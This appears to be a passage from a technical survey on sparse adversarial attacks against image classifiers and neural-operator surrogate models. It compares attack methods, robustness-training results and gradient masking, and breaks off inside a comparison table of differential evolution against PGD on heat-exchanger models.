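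Even on those models, the gradient can be useful for other kinds of sparse change. One of the two was trained with TRADES, a method that balances accuracy on unaltered images against robustness. When Zhong and Liu let the attacker change any 20 pixels, this model kept 81.7% robust accuracy under the better version of Sparse-PGD and 61.8% under Sparse-RS. When the attacker could change one whole row instead, Sparse-PGD was the stronger attack, with robust accuracy of 54.6% compared with 83.1% under Sparse-RS. A CIFAR-10 image has only 32 rows, so the harder part is probably choosing the colours, which Sparse-PGD can adjust gradually.

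### Accepting every step or only improvements

PGD and Sparse-PGD keep every step, whether or not it brings the attack closer to success. This works when most steps help, but under a pixel-count limit most don't. On the nine CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, the 2026 paper estimates that swapping a random changed pixel for a random unchanged one lowers the margin only 0.9% to 1.8% of the time. Following the gradient's rankings closely raises this to only 6.6% to 12.5%.

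The alternative is greedy acceptance, Sparse-RS's rule of keeping a candidate only if it actually lowers the margin. The earlier example shows how much this rule can matter. The image has 1,024 pixels, of which 50 are helpful, and the attacker may change 20 pixels and needs ten of them to be helpful.

If the attack accepts every step and its choices are unrelated to which pixels help, the chance that any given set of 20 contains ten helpful ones is at most

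$$\binom{20}{10}\left(\frac{50}{1024}\right)^{10} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-8},$$

so success takes on the order of 70 million steps or more. The exact chance is about one in 250 million.

With greedy acceptance, the attack never loses a helpful pixel. If it already has j of them, a random swap replaces an unhelpful pixel with a helpful one with probability

$$p_j = \frac{20-j}{20}\cdot\frac{50-j}{1004}.$$

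The first helpful pixel takes about 20 steps on average and the tenth takes about 45. All ten together take about 300.

These figures assume that every helpful pixel lowers the margin by the same amount, that the other pixels have no effect, and that the effects add up. The measurements give some support to the last assumption, since on all 17 models the effect of a swap correlated at 0.95 or higher with the sum of the effects of adding one pixel and removing the other. The figures also assume that the attack's choices carry no information, which is less realistic. A gradient attack needs far fewer than 70 million steps wherever its gradient is informative, so the example describes the worst case for accepting every step.

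Croce and colleagues had derived the same kind of formula for Sparse-RS on a linear model. The formula also shows why a good ranking of pixels to remove is valuable. If the attacker needed all 20 changed pixels to be helpful, the search would take about 2,070 steps. The last pixel would take about 650 of those, because random search must pick the one remaining unhelpful pixel out of 20 and, in the same step, choose one of the 31 unused helpful pixels. If it knew which pixel to remove, the last swap would take about 32 steps.

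Combining gradient proposals with a check of the true function is an older idea. Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021) used it in *Oops I Took A Gradient* to sample from probability distributions over discrete data. Their method uses the gradient to guess which bit to flip, then evaluates the true function to decide whether to keep the flip. It sometimes accepts a less probable state because it has to sample the whole distribution instead of finding the best point.

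Grathwohl and colleagues prove that using the gradient to estimate the effect of each flip is at least exp(−LD²/2) times as efficient per step as evaluating every possible flip, where L is the curvature and D the length of the move. The error bound for pixels contains the same product, half the curvature times the squared distance. For one model of magnetic spins on a grid, the fraction is 67% regardless of grid size, while using the gradient reduces the computation per step by a factor proportional to the number of spins.

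### Gradient-guided random search step by step

GRS uses the gradient to propose changes and greedy acceptance to decide which ones to keep.

1. Change k random pixels to random colours, then compute the margin and the gradient.
2. Set the number of pixels to swap, q, which shrinks from 80% of k to 1 during the run, as in Sparse-RS.
3. For every unchanged pixel, predict how far the margin would fall if each colour channel moved to whichever end of its range the gradient favours.
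4. For every changed pixel, predict how far the margin would rise if the attack restored the original colour.
5. Draw q pixels to add, loosely favouring those with the largest predicted fall, and q to restore, more strongly favouring those with the smallest predicted rise.
6. Give each new pixel the extreme colour that the gradient's signs favour.
7. Run the model on the result. If the margin has fallen, keep the swap; otherwise go back to the previous set.
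8. After a rejected swap, put its pixels on a "tabu" list, so that the attack doesn't propose them again until it next accepts a swap or runs short of other pixels.
9. Repeat steps 2 to 8 until the model misclassifies the image or the steps run out.

A temperature T controls how closely the draws in step 5 follow the ranking. GRS standardizes the scores and draws each pixel with a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is how many standard deviations the pixel's score is above the average. A pixel four standard deviations above the average is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average pixel at T = 4, but 55 times as likely at T = 1. GRS uses T = 4 for adding pixels and T = 1 for removing them.

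The high temperature for additions matters most on ImageNet, where a few pixels have extreme scores. On three of the robust models, even a temperature of 2 would concentrate the draws on the equivalent of two pixels out of about 50,000, and the top-ranked pixels there tend to be bad choices. In a test on 500 images held out from the final evaluation, lowering the temperature for additions from 4 to 1 weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy from 7.4% to 13.0% on one ResNet-50 and from 7.8% to 11.0% on another.

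Each step takes one forward and one backward pass. The algorithm as written computes a gradient even for rejected candidates and then discards it, so checking the margin first could save much of this computation.

### Results against sparse-AutoAttack

The main comparison tested GRS against sparse-AutoAttack in 13 CIFAR-10 settings and on five ImageNet models, with 10,000 steps per attack. GRS was stronger or within one percentage point in 17 of these 18 settings. It was significantly stronger in eight, significantly weaker in one, and not significantly different in nine. The significance test used only images that exactly one of the two attacks broke.

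The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for ten of the settings. "Best member" is the strongest single attack in sparse-AutoAttack, and the last column shows a version of GRS that accepts every swap.

| Model | Pixels | Best member | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | GRS, accepting every swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 5 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10 PreAct ResNet-18, trained against ℓ∞ | 20 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 26.1 |
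| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, trained against ℓ∞ | 20 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 5.0 | 25.6 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, trained against ℓ2 | 20 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 24.4 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Sparse-PGD with TRADES | 20 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 | 87.2 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, standard training | 50 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 27.3 |
| ImageNet ResNet-18, trained against ℓ∞ | 50 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 13.1 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, trained against ℓ∞ (first) | 50 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 22.9 |
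| ImageNet ResNet-50, trained against ℓ∞ (second) | 50 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 18.9 |
| ImageNet XCiT, trained against ℓ∞ | 50 | 30.5 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 43.7 |

GRS also needs less computation. Each step takes as much computation as three forward passes, compared with up to seven for sparse-AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images, while the three members of sparse-AutoAttack, each run on every image, took 527 to 699 seconds. Part of that difference comes from the slow official code for Sparse-RS.

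Across the CIFAR-10 settings, GRS broke 455 images that sparse-AutoAttack missed, but sparse-AutoAttack still broke 263 that GRS missed. On the XCiT model, combining them lowered robust accuracy to 23.4%, three percentage points below GRS alone, so it is worth running both when there is enough compute.

### How much acceptance and the gradient each contribute

When GRS accepted every swap, it failed on 9 to 29 percentage points more images, by far the largest effect of any single change to the attack. Removing the tabu list raised robust accuracy by 4.0 points on the TRADES model and by 1.1 to 2.0 points on three robust ImageNet models, and made little difference elsewhere.

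The paper tested the uses of the gradient on five CIFAR-10 settings, with an earlier version of GRS that was about equally strong on those settings. Choosing new colours at random instead of by the gradient's signs weakened the attack by 0.9 to 2.5 points, and choosing pixels at random weakened it by 0.5 to 1.3. Removing the gradient altogether weakened it by 1.3 to 5.9 points. The gradient clearly helps, but GRS depends much more on greedy acceptance.

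Greedy acceptance would not necessarily improve Sparse-PGD by 9 to 29 points. GRS can use loose, mostly unhelpful proposals because it rejects the bad ones. When it accepted every proposal, it was weaker than projected Sparse-PGD on all ten models in the table, so Sparse-PGD's update rules must offset some of the harm from accepting every step.

### Losses and an unexplained success

On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained against ℓ2 attacks, GRS lost to sparse-AutoAttack by 1.7 points. Even when the earlier version of GRS ran for 23,000 steps, using about as much computation as sparse-AutoAttack, it left 5.6% robust accuracy, compared with 4.7% for sparse-AutoAttack. GRS also lost on the standard ImageNet ResNet-50 with 100 pixels, leaving 0.9% robust accuracy compared with 0.3%. Because GRS needs gradients, it can't replace Sparse-RS when the attacker sees only the model's outputs.

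Some of the attack's settings may work better on the models used to choose them. The paper chose the temperature for removals, the tabu list and the use of swaps alone by comparing nine variants on two ImageNet models. On new images, these choices improved the attack by 2.3 and 2.8 points on those two models and by 0.9 to 1.6 points on the other three.

The error bound explains these results only in general terms. The paper never estimates the curvature λ, so the bound can't predict whether the gradient will work on a given model. ReLU networks also don't strictly satisfy the bound's assumption, because their gradient jumps at the boundaries between linear regions and no finite λ covers a change that crosses one.

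The measurements don't explain every result. On the two models trained against Sparse-PGD, the gradient's rankings were worse than chance and its choice of colours was no better than chance. GRS's proposals also lowered the margin slightly less often than those of Sparse-RS. Yet GRS matched Sparse-RS on one of the models and beat it by 3.4 points on the other, where it broke 101 images that Sparse-RS missed and missed 33 that Sparse-RS broke. The gradient's choice of colours also helped on that second model, since replacing it with random colours raised robust accuracy from 58.0% to 60.3%.

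The paper leaves the reason open, but one possibility is that the measurements are averages over the first 1,000 of 10,000 steps, while the two attacks differed on only 134 of 2,000 images. The gradient could be useful on those images, or later in the search, without affecting the averages much.

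## Tests of PGD-trained models against sparse attacks

Training a network against ℓ∞ PGD, which makes small changes to every pixel, only partly protects it against sparse attacks, which make large changes to a few pixels. On CIFAR-10, this training makes a network somewhat harder to fool with sparse changes, but on MNIST, the best-known network trained this way was about as easy to fool with them as an ordinary network.

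### Early attacks on the MNIST network

Mądry and colleagues' MNIST challenge didn't let attackers change any pixel by more than 0.3, which rules out most sparse attacks. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, lifted that limit. They used the elastic-net attack, which looks for a change that is small in both ℓ1 and ℓ2 size:

$$\min_{x'} \; c\, f(x') + \beta \,\|x'-x\|_1 + \|x'-x\|_2^2.$$

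Here f is the highest score among the other classes minus the target class's score. It stops falling once the target leads by a chosen amount κ, so a larger κ gives a more confident misclassification. A larger β favours changing fewer pixels.

Sharma and Chen computed changes that fooled three ordinary networks of the same design as the defended one, then tried the altered images on the defended network without using its gradients. With a randomly chosen wrong label as the target, the elastic-net attack succeeded on 98.5% of images. PGD succeeded on 68.5% at its best budget, 0.6, or 75.1% without the random start. When any wrong label counted as success, both attacks succeeded almost every time, but the total change averaged 58 for the elastic-net attack and 271 for PGD.

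These changes are sparser than PGD's, but they still affect many pixels. The targeted attack's total change averaged 93, and no pixel can change by more than 1, so it changed at least 93 of the 784 pixels on average. The evidence that the attack's images look cleaner is also weaker than it seems, because Sharma and Chen's side-by-side examples use κ = 10. At that setting, the untargeted attack succeeded on only 39.9% of images, while PGD succeeded on 99.9% at the budget they compared it with.

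Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, minimized the number of changed pixels instead. Their pointwise attack turns random pixels black or white until the network's label changes. It then goes through the changed pixels repeatedly, restoring any that aren't needed to keep the image misclassified, until it can't restore any more. The attack needs only the network's predictions. They concluded that the smallest ℓ0 and ℓ2 changes that caused misclassification were no larger for Mądry and colleagues' network than for an undefended one.

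They also found that the network did little better under the ℓ∞ limit than a much simpler defence that rounds every pixel to black or white. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so rounding undoes a change of 0.3, but it doesn't help when an attacker turns a black pixel white.

Training with a larger ℓ∞ budget doesn't solve the problem. When Sharma and Chen repeated the training with budgets from 0.4 to 1.0, accuracy on unaltered images fell in all but one case to 11.35%, the score a network gets by calling every digit a one. The earlier example of uniform grey images shows that failure is inevitable at 0.5 and above, but training also collapsed at 0.4, where it isn't inevitable.

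Schott and colleagues described the network as overfitted to the ℓ∞ limit. Tramèr and Boneh call that "somewhat unfair", since the network was trained to resist ℓ∞ changes and does so. Their point is fair for the network's ℓ∞ score, but Mądry and colleagues also described their networks as "robust to a wide range of adversarial attacks" and suggested that secure neural networks were within reach. The sparse results are a fair objection to those broader statements.

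### Why gradient attacks missed the weakness

Tramèr and Boneh trained their own MNIST network against ℓ∞ changes of 0.3, using Mądry and colleagues' design. They then attacked it with an ℓ1 budget of 10, which is enough to turn ten black pixels white. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 images.

| Network | SLIDE (uses gradients) | Pointwise attack (no gradients) | All ℓ1 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
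| Standard training | 13.0% | 72.1% | 12.4% |
| Trained against ℓ∞ changes | 66.9% | 15.0% | 12.1% |

ℓ∞ training did not make the network more robust to ℓ1 changes when measured with the combined attacks, although it seems to have helped a great deal when measured with SLIDE alone.

The cause is in the network's first layer, which learned filters of the form ReLU(a(x − 0.3)), where x is a pixel's value and a is a positive constant. A black pixel can rise to 0.3 without changing the filter's output, which is how the network resists ℓ∞ attacks. If the pixel rises to 0.8, the output becomes 0.5a. But the filter's slope is zero when the pixel is black, so a gradient attack can't use it to detect that a large change would help. The pointwise attack doesn't need the slope, because it makes the large change and checks the label.

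This is gradient masking, although nobody designed the network to hide its gradients. It can reverse the ranking of two defences. Under ℓ2 PGD with a budget of 2, the ℓ∞-trained network kept 78.1% accuracy, while a network trained against ℓ2 changes kept 74.7%. When Tramèr and Boneh added other attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients, accuracy fell to 11.3% for the ℓ∞-trained network and 71.8% for the ℓ2-trained one.

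### The conflict between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 robustness

In the artificial task described earlier, the ℓ∞ attacker can reverse the many weak coordinates and the ℓ1 attacker can reverse the one strong coordinate, so no classifier can resist both.

Tramèr and Boneh's proof relies on inputs that could have come from either attack. Suppose the strong coordinate points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. The input may be a +1 example after the ℓ∞ attacker reversed its weak coordinates, or a −1 example after the ℓ1 attacker reversed its strong coordinate. The two cases have the same distribution, so the classifier can't distinguish them, and whichever label it gives is wrong in one of them.

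Let p be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on such inputs, and q the probability that it answers +1 when the strong coordinate points to −1 and the weak ones to +1. If the two classes are equally common, its accuracy under the two attacks is

$$A_\infty = \tfrac12(1 + p - q), \qquad A_1 = \tfrac12(1 + q - p).$$

The accuracies under the two attacks always add up to 1. If the strong coordinate matches the label 95% of the time, a classifier that reads only that coordinate has 95% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and 5% under the ℓ1 attack. The proof uses one particular change of each kind, so the best attacks can only lower the total.

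Tramèr and Boneh then looked for the same conflict in real images. They used budgets of 0.3 (ℓ∞) and 10 (ℓ1) for MNIST, and 4/255 (ℓ∞) and about 7.8 (ℓ1) for CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Training | MNIST, ℓ∞ | MNIST, ℓ1 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0 | 12.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against ℓ∞ | 91.1 | 12.1 | 71.0 | 16.4 |
| Against ℓ1 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 53.4 | 66.2 |
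| Against the worst attack for each image | 71.7 | 62.6 | 65.7 | 62.5 |
| Against every attack on each image | 76.7 | 53.9 | 64.1 | 60.8 |

A network's ℓ∞ score is a poor guide to its ℓ1 score. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ1-trained network did 18 points worse than the ℓ∞-trained one under the ℓ∞ attack but 50 points better under the ℓ1 attacks.

But the conflict is much milder on real images than in the theorem. If the theorem applied, each network's two scores could add up to at most 100%. The CIFAR-10 network trained on the worst attack for each image totals 128%, and even on MNIST the same method gives 134%. Later ℓ1 attacks are stronger than the ones in this test and would probably lower the ℓ1 scores, but the CIFAR-10 network's ℓ1 score would have to fall by 28 points to bring its total down to 100%.

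### Training against several limits at once

The models in the last two rows of the table were trained with different rules, both of which run an attack under each limit on every training image. The "max" rule trains on whichever altered image has the highest loss, while the "avg" rule trains on all of them. The max rule suits an attacker who can choose the kind of change for each image.

Against that attacker, the max-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 61.1% accuracy. Without a conflict between the two limits, one network could match the best specialised network under each and keep up to 66.2%, so covering both limits reduced robust accuracy by about five points. Both CIFAR-10 networks trained this way reached 100% accuracy on the training data, so the difficulty was generalizing to new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorized more because they couldn't find features that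 resist both kinds of change.

On MNIST, where training also covered ℓ2 changes, the best accuracy was only 52.4% when the attacker could choose among the three limits, partly because these networks learned the same threshold filters. They resisted ℓ∞ attacks and the gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in training, but gradient-free attacks still fooled them. Tramèr and Boneh suggest including gradient-free attacks in training, although that takes much more computation.

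Even without those attacks, the computation grows in proportion to the number of limits. The list of limits may also leave out combinations that the attacker can use. A CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ changes and against small rotations and shifts kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one kind of change, but 56.0% when the attacker could combine them.

### Robust accuracy by type of training

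Zhong and Liu measured how much each kind of training helps by running sparse-AutoAttack on the whole CIFAR-10 test set with a limit of 20 changed pixels.

| Training | Models | Accuracy, unaltered images | Robust accuracy, 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ∞, budget 8/255 | 4 | 84.6–92.4% | 5.3–6.7% |
| Against ℓ2, budget 0.5 | 4 | 89.8–95.2% | 4.9–14.1% |
| Against ℓ1, budget 12 | 2 | 76.2–80.7% | 16.8–16.9% |
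| Against PGD₀ | 2 | 77.5–90.0% | 2.4–4.5% |
| Against Sparse-PGD | 2 | 84.5–89.8% | 36.2–61.7% |

Zhong and Liu suggest that ℓ1 training helps most among the first four kinds because the ℓ1 limit is the closest convex substitute for a pixel-count limit, and because ℓ1 attacks tend to produce fairly sparse changes. The models also differ in design and training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of the limit.

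Training against a sparse attack helps only if that attack is strong. One of the two PGD₀-trained models had 56.0% accuracy under PGD₀ but 2.4% under sparse-AutoAttack, a lower accuracy than any ℓ∞-trained model had under that attack.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports similar results on a smaller set of images. Five ℓ∞-trained models kept 5.2% to 8.9% robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack with 20 pixels. Adding the paper's own attack, gradient-guided random search, lowered this to 2.6% to 7.4%. By comparison, the best ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues tested kept 67.8% accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255.

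Twenty pixels is a demanding limit, so the results there do not show that ℓ∞ training achieves almost nothing against sparse attacks. The same paper also tested some models at other limits, and the table gives robust accuracy in per cent under sparse-AutoAttack.

| Model | 5 pixels | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 5.7 | 0.1 | – | – | – |
| Trained against ℓ∞ | 44.3 | 23.6 | 10.8 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
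| Trained against ℓ2 | 59.7 | 31.3 | 13.2 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| Trained against Sparse-PGD | 72.9 | 59.2 | 47.2 | 35.2 | 19.5 |

The first two models have the same design. When the attack changed 5 pixels, the ℓ∞-trained model kept 44.3% accuracy and the ordinary one 5.7%. The attacker had to change about 20 pixels to damage the ℓ∞-trained model as much as 5 pixels damaged the ordinary one. Some of this improvement may come from the extra generated images in the ℓ∞-trained model's training data.

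The ℓ2-trained model did better than the ℓ∞-trained one at budgets of 5, 10 and 15 pixels, but slightly worse at 20 and 30. The ranking also depended on the budget in Scionis and colleagues' tests.

### Why fast sparse training fails

Both Sparse-PGD-trained models used 20 attack steps per training batch, which makes training slow. When Zhong and colleagues used a single step instead, robust accuracy at 20 pixels fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for the model with ordinary adversarial training and from 61.7% to 31.0% for the one trained with TRADES.

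The one-step attack changes the wrong pixels, as the earlier scaling test suggested, so the model learns to resist changes that a stronger attack wouldn't make. Training with a higher pixel limit than the test uses reduces this problem because it covers more pixels. The 20-step models used a training limit of 120 pixels, six times the test limit. With one-step attacks, though, a higher limit made training unstable and lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

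Zhong and colleagues attribute the instability to a rough loss surface. Adversarial training adjusts the weights using the gradient at the altered image. If a slight adjustment makes a different set of pixels the best ones to attack, the altered image changes abruptly, and so does the gradient. They prove that, for two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂ with worst-case changes δ₁ and δ₂, the two gradients differ by at most

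$$A\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + B\,\|\delta_1-\delta_2\| + C,$$

where A, B and C depend on how smooth the model is. The first term vanishes as the weights approach each other, but the second can remain large if the worst-case changes are far apart.

Zhong and colleagues list the usual CIFAR-10 training budgets as 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2, 24 for ℓ1 and 120 pixels for sparse changes. The sparse budget allows changes that are much farther apart than the other budgets do. Two changes to separate sets of 120 pixels can differ by a Euclidean distance of 26.8, compared with at most 3.5 for two ℓ∞ changes, 1.0 for two ℓ2 changes and 6.9 for two ℓ1 changes.

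This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that the loss is rough. Zhong and colleagues also measured how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. The loss curved more sharply when the attacker could change a single pixel than under any of the other three limits at their usual budgets.

They tried two ways of smoothing the loss: mixing the loss on unaltered images with the loss on attacked ones, and using soft labels, which give some probability to the incorrect classes. When training used one-step attacks, mixing the losses alone raised robust accuracy only from 0.0% to 2.6%. A method that takes soft labels from the model's past predictions and gives training images different weights raised it to 29.3%. Combining this method with TRADES, which uses both kinds of smoothing, and adding random noise to the training images raised it to 63.0%.

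Soft labels helped far more than mixing the losses, which doesn't quite fit the theory. According to the theorems, mixing the losses shrinks the term that depends on the distance between worst-case changes, whereas soft labels only limit how steep the loss can be. Smoothing clearly works, but the jumps in the gradient can't fully explain the failure.

The combined method took 50 minutes to train, while the best 20-step method took five hours and 22 minutes and reached 65.5%. Smoothing may also reduce gradient masking. On the original 20-step TRADES model, Sparse-RS was about 20 points stronger than the better version of Sparse-PGD. On the smoothed one-step model, Sparse-PGD left 67.2% robust accuracy and Sparse-RS left 65.4%, so the gradient attack was almost as strong as the random search. However, the smoothed model's accuracy on unaltered images was 82.5%, compared with 89.8% for the original.

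Sparse training also protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. Zhong and Liu found that their sparse-trained TRADES model kept 61.7% accuracy when the attacker could change 20 scattered pixels, but only 26.7% when the attacker could change one five-by-five patch. Training on such patches raised accuracy against them to 55.9%.

### What "stronger" means when the budgets differ

A limit of 8/255 on the change to each coordinate and a limit of 20 changed pixels have no common scale. A tester who calls an attack under one limit stronger than an attack under the other has to explain what makes the two limits comparable.

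Sparse and dense attacks can be compared by how much they reduce a linear margin, but this is evidently a poor guide to networks trained against one of the two. By the earlier estimate for equal derivatives, a dense change of 8/255 reduces the margin about as much as changing 32 to 64 pixels, so a 20-pixel attack should be weaker. Yet 20-pixel attacks defeat ℓ∞-trained models on most images, while the best of these models withstand dense changes of 8/255 on about two thirds of images.

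Comparing attacks at equal visibility would suit an attacker who has to avoid notice. Sharma and Chen argue that ℓ∞ size is a bad measure of visibility, since an image can still look clean when a few pixels change a lot. But Zhong and Liu acknowledge that people can see sparse changes too, because nothing limits how much each pixel changes, so a low pixel count doesn't guarantee invisibility either.

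They also tested attacks that had to be both sparse and faint, on an undefended network for a 100-class version of ImageNet. When the attacker could change only a circle of 208 pixels, about 0.4% of the image, robust accuracy was 8.8% with changes of up to 64/255 and 44.2% with changes of up to 8/255. When the region was a larger one shaped like a letter A, about 3.5% of the image, robust accuracy was only 2.0% even with changes of up to 8/255. A sparse attack can therefore lose much of its strength when its changes must be as faint as a dense attack's, unless it can cover a larger area.

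A third basis is what the attacker can do, or how much effort it takes. Someone who can edit an image file can change every pixel as easily as one, so a pixel-count limit makes sense only if it stands for something else, such as visibility. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can change one region as much as they like but can't touch the rest. Zhong and Liu give this example, along with broken pixels in an LED screen. For attackers limited to a few pixels or one region, the relevant test is a sparse or patch attack, however well the model resists ℓ∞ PGD.

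Even when attacks are measured in a single norm, the size of the budget can decide which network looks more robust. Schott and colleagues compared Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network with a version of their own classifier that rounds pixels to black or white. Mądry and colleagues' network did better at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, but the rounding classifier would have done better at 0.35.

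## A case outside images: single-sensor attacks on models of a heat exchanger

Sparse attacks also work on models that predict physical quantities. Roy and colleagues changed between one and ten of the 102 inputs to four models of a heat exchanger and shifted many of the predictions by more than 30%. Their search, which uses no gradients, usually beat PGD, but they gave it far more computation than PGD and only partly explained PGD's settings.

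### The models and the attack

The models are neural operators, networks trained to replace slow physics simulations. Engineers use them in digital twins, which are models of real equipment that take in sensor readings as the equipment runs. Here the equipment is a simulated rectangular channel with heated walls. The 102 inputs are the speed and temperature of the fluid at the inlet and the heat entering through the wall at 100 points along the channel. From these, each model predicts the pressure and three components of velocity at 3,977 places, a total of 15,908 numbers. A full simulation takes 45 to 90 minutes, while a model takes about two milliseconds.

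Roy and colleagues trained the four models on 1,236 simulations and tested them on 310 others, where the average error was between 1.3% and 1.5%. The models differ mainly in how they process the inputs and build the output. S-DeepONet processes the 100 heat values one after another and bases its prediction on its final state. POD-DeepONet predicts how to mix 32 fixed flow patterns. MIMONet and NOMAD take in all the heat values at once, and their outputs aren't limited to mixes of those patterns.

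The attacker may replace 1, 3, 5 or 10 inputs with any value within one standard deviation of that input's training average. For inlet speed, that means between 4.25 and 4.77 metres per second, while the simulations cover 4.0 to 5.0. Because this rule limits the new value rather than the size of the change, the attacker can change a speed of 5.0 by up to 2.9 standard deviations, but can change the average speed, 4.51, by at most one.

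The attack searches with differential evolution, as the one-pixel attack does, but changes inputs instead of pixels. It keeps 40 candidates for each input to be changed and runs for up to 150 generations, so changing one input can take about 6,000 runs of the model and changing ten can take about 60,000. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals but must be able to alter sensor readings before they reach the model. Roy and colleagues assumed the attacker could do this and did not test a deployed system.

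### How often the attack succeeded

An attack succeeds if it changes the prediction by more than a chosen percentage, measured as the Euclidean length of the change divided by that of the original prediction. The table gives success rates in per cent at the main threshold of 30%.

| Model | 1 input | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 9.4 | 13.1 | 22.6 | 36.1 |
| NOMAD | 8.6 | 22.6 | 47.7 | 62.3 |
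| S-DeepONet | 17.1 | 94.5 | 100 | 100 |
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5 | 25.2 | 28.4 | 29.6 |

Changing one input was usually not enough to make a model fail, and with three changed, only S-DeepONet failed almost every time. The success rate depends heavily on the threshold for failure. With one changed input, the attack succeeded in 87% to 100% of cases at a threshold of 10%, in 52% to 71% at 20%, and in none at 40%. Roy and colleagues chose these thresholds, which don't correspond to any safety limit for the equipment.

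The percentages also depend on how the outputs are scaled. In successful attacks, the average error in pressure was between 51% and 73%, but the pressures in the training data range only from 98,450 to 102,380 pascals, a spread of about 4%. The errors almost certainly refer to rescaled outputs, so a 30% error doesn't mean the predicted pressure is 30% off in pascals.

With 50 random attempts per case, Roy and colleagues succeeded in 0% to 8.7% of cases, depending on the model and the number of inputs. They conclude that differential evolution exploits real structure in the models. This is clearly right for S-DeepONet with three inputs, where differential evolution succeeded in 94.5% of cases and random changes in 1.0%.

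Random changes are a weaker control for one-input attacks. On the other three models, every successful one-input attack changed the inlet speed or the inlet temperature. A random choice among 102 inputs picks one of those two once in 51 attempts on average, so most cases had about one relevant attempt out of 50. Trying random values of just those two inputs would have been a fairer test.

### Whether a changed prediction is a wrong one

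Roy and colleagues measured how far an attack moved the model's prediction from its original value, but they did not rerun the simulation with the altered inputs. If the inlet speed falls from 5.0 to 4.25 metres per second, the real flow slows down too, so even a perfect model would change its prediction and the attack would appear to have succeeded.

Sun (2025), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, makes this objection in general terms. A perfect model's prediction matches the simulation at every input, however far the prediction moves. Sun therefore recomputes the correct answer for each altered input during the attack.

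This choice also affects which attack is strongest. On Burgers' equation, a standard test problem in fluid dynamics, Sun compared gradient attacks that maximized how far the prediction moved with attacks that maximized its gap from the simulation. At the largest budget, the average gap was 0.099 for the attacks that maximized movement and 0.726 for those that maximized the gap. Maximizing movement can therefore count correct responses as errors and still miss the largest real errors.

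An impossibility theorem in the heat-exchanger study has the same problem. Roy and colleagues prove that, as a model and its derivatives become more accurate, the amount an attacker can move the model's output approaches the amount the true system would move. They interpret this as a conflict between accuracy and robustness, but it also means that a perfect simulation would count as vulnerable under their definition.

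A false speed reading is still dangerous for a plant operator, because the real speed hasn't changed and the prediction no longer describes the plant. But this is a sensor security problem, which a more accurate model wouldn't solve. Replacing one ordinary inlet speed with another also tends to produce an ordinary-looking flow, which helps explain why every successful one-input attack passed a check for unusual outputs.

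The attacks on S-DeepONet's heat inputs are better evidence of a faulty model. POD-DeepONet's output hardly responds to the 100 heat values, with sensitivities of around 10⁻¹², yet its test error was only 1.5%. The true pressure and velocity must therefore depend very little on the heat input in these simulations. If changing three heat values moves S-DeepONet's prediction by more than 30%, the new prediction is almost certainly wrong. Between 40% and 51% of the successful attacks on S-DeepONet with three or more inputs, counted across all four thresholds, changed only heat values.

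Those attacks are less realistic than they seem. In the simulations, heat along the channel always follows half a sine wave that varies only in height and is close to zero at both ends. S-DeepONet's attacks concentrate on the last few points, where the lowest value the attacker can set is 6,285 watts per square metre. The altered profile therefore jumps suddenly where every training profile tapers off. Roy and colleagues argue that altered inputs stay within the convex hull of the training data, meaning that they are mixtures of training inputs. This is true of each input separately but not of the whole profile, because mixing sine waves of the same shape only produces that shape again. Comparing neighbouring sensors would expose such an attack.

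The jump also helps explain why the model fails, because no training example had one heat value change while the others stayed the same. S-DeepONet processes the values in order, so the last ones have the most direct effect on the final state, which the model uses for every part of the prediction.

A follow-up study, *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Roy, Chakraborty and Alam, 2026), did measure error against the simulation. Adding a smooth bump to about 20 of the 64 inputs of a model of Burgers' equation raised the error from 3.27% to 12.15% under standard training. This confirms that neural operators can make real errors under attack, but the bump is not a sparse change, and the problem is much simpler than the heat exchanger.

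The same study's best defence had an error of 1.21% on unaltered inputs and 0.83% under attack. The attacker could have left the inputs unchanged, so a search that maximized this error should not have reduced it. The search probably maximized a different quantity, or the two figures come from different inputs. The study left PGD for future work.

### Differential evolution against PGD

For the heat exchanger, Roy and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps, each 0.01 standard deviations of an input. The table gives success rates in per cent at the 30% threshold.

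| Model | Attack | 1 input | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | PGD | 0 | 10 | 10 | 36 |
| MIMONet | Differential evolution | 12 | 16 | 30 | 36 |
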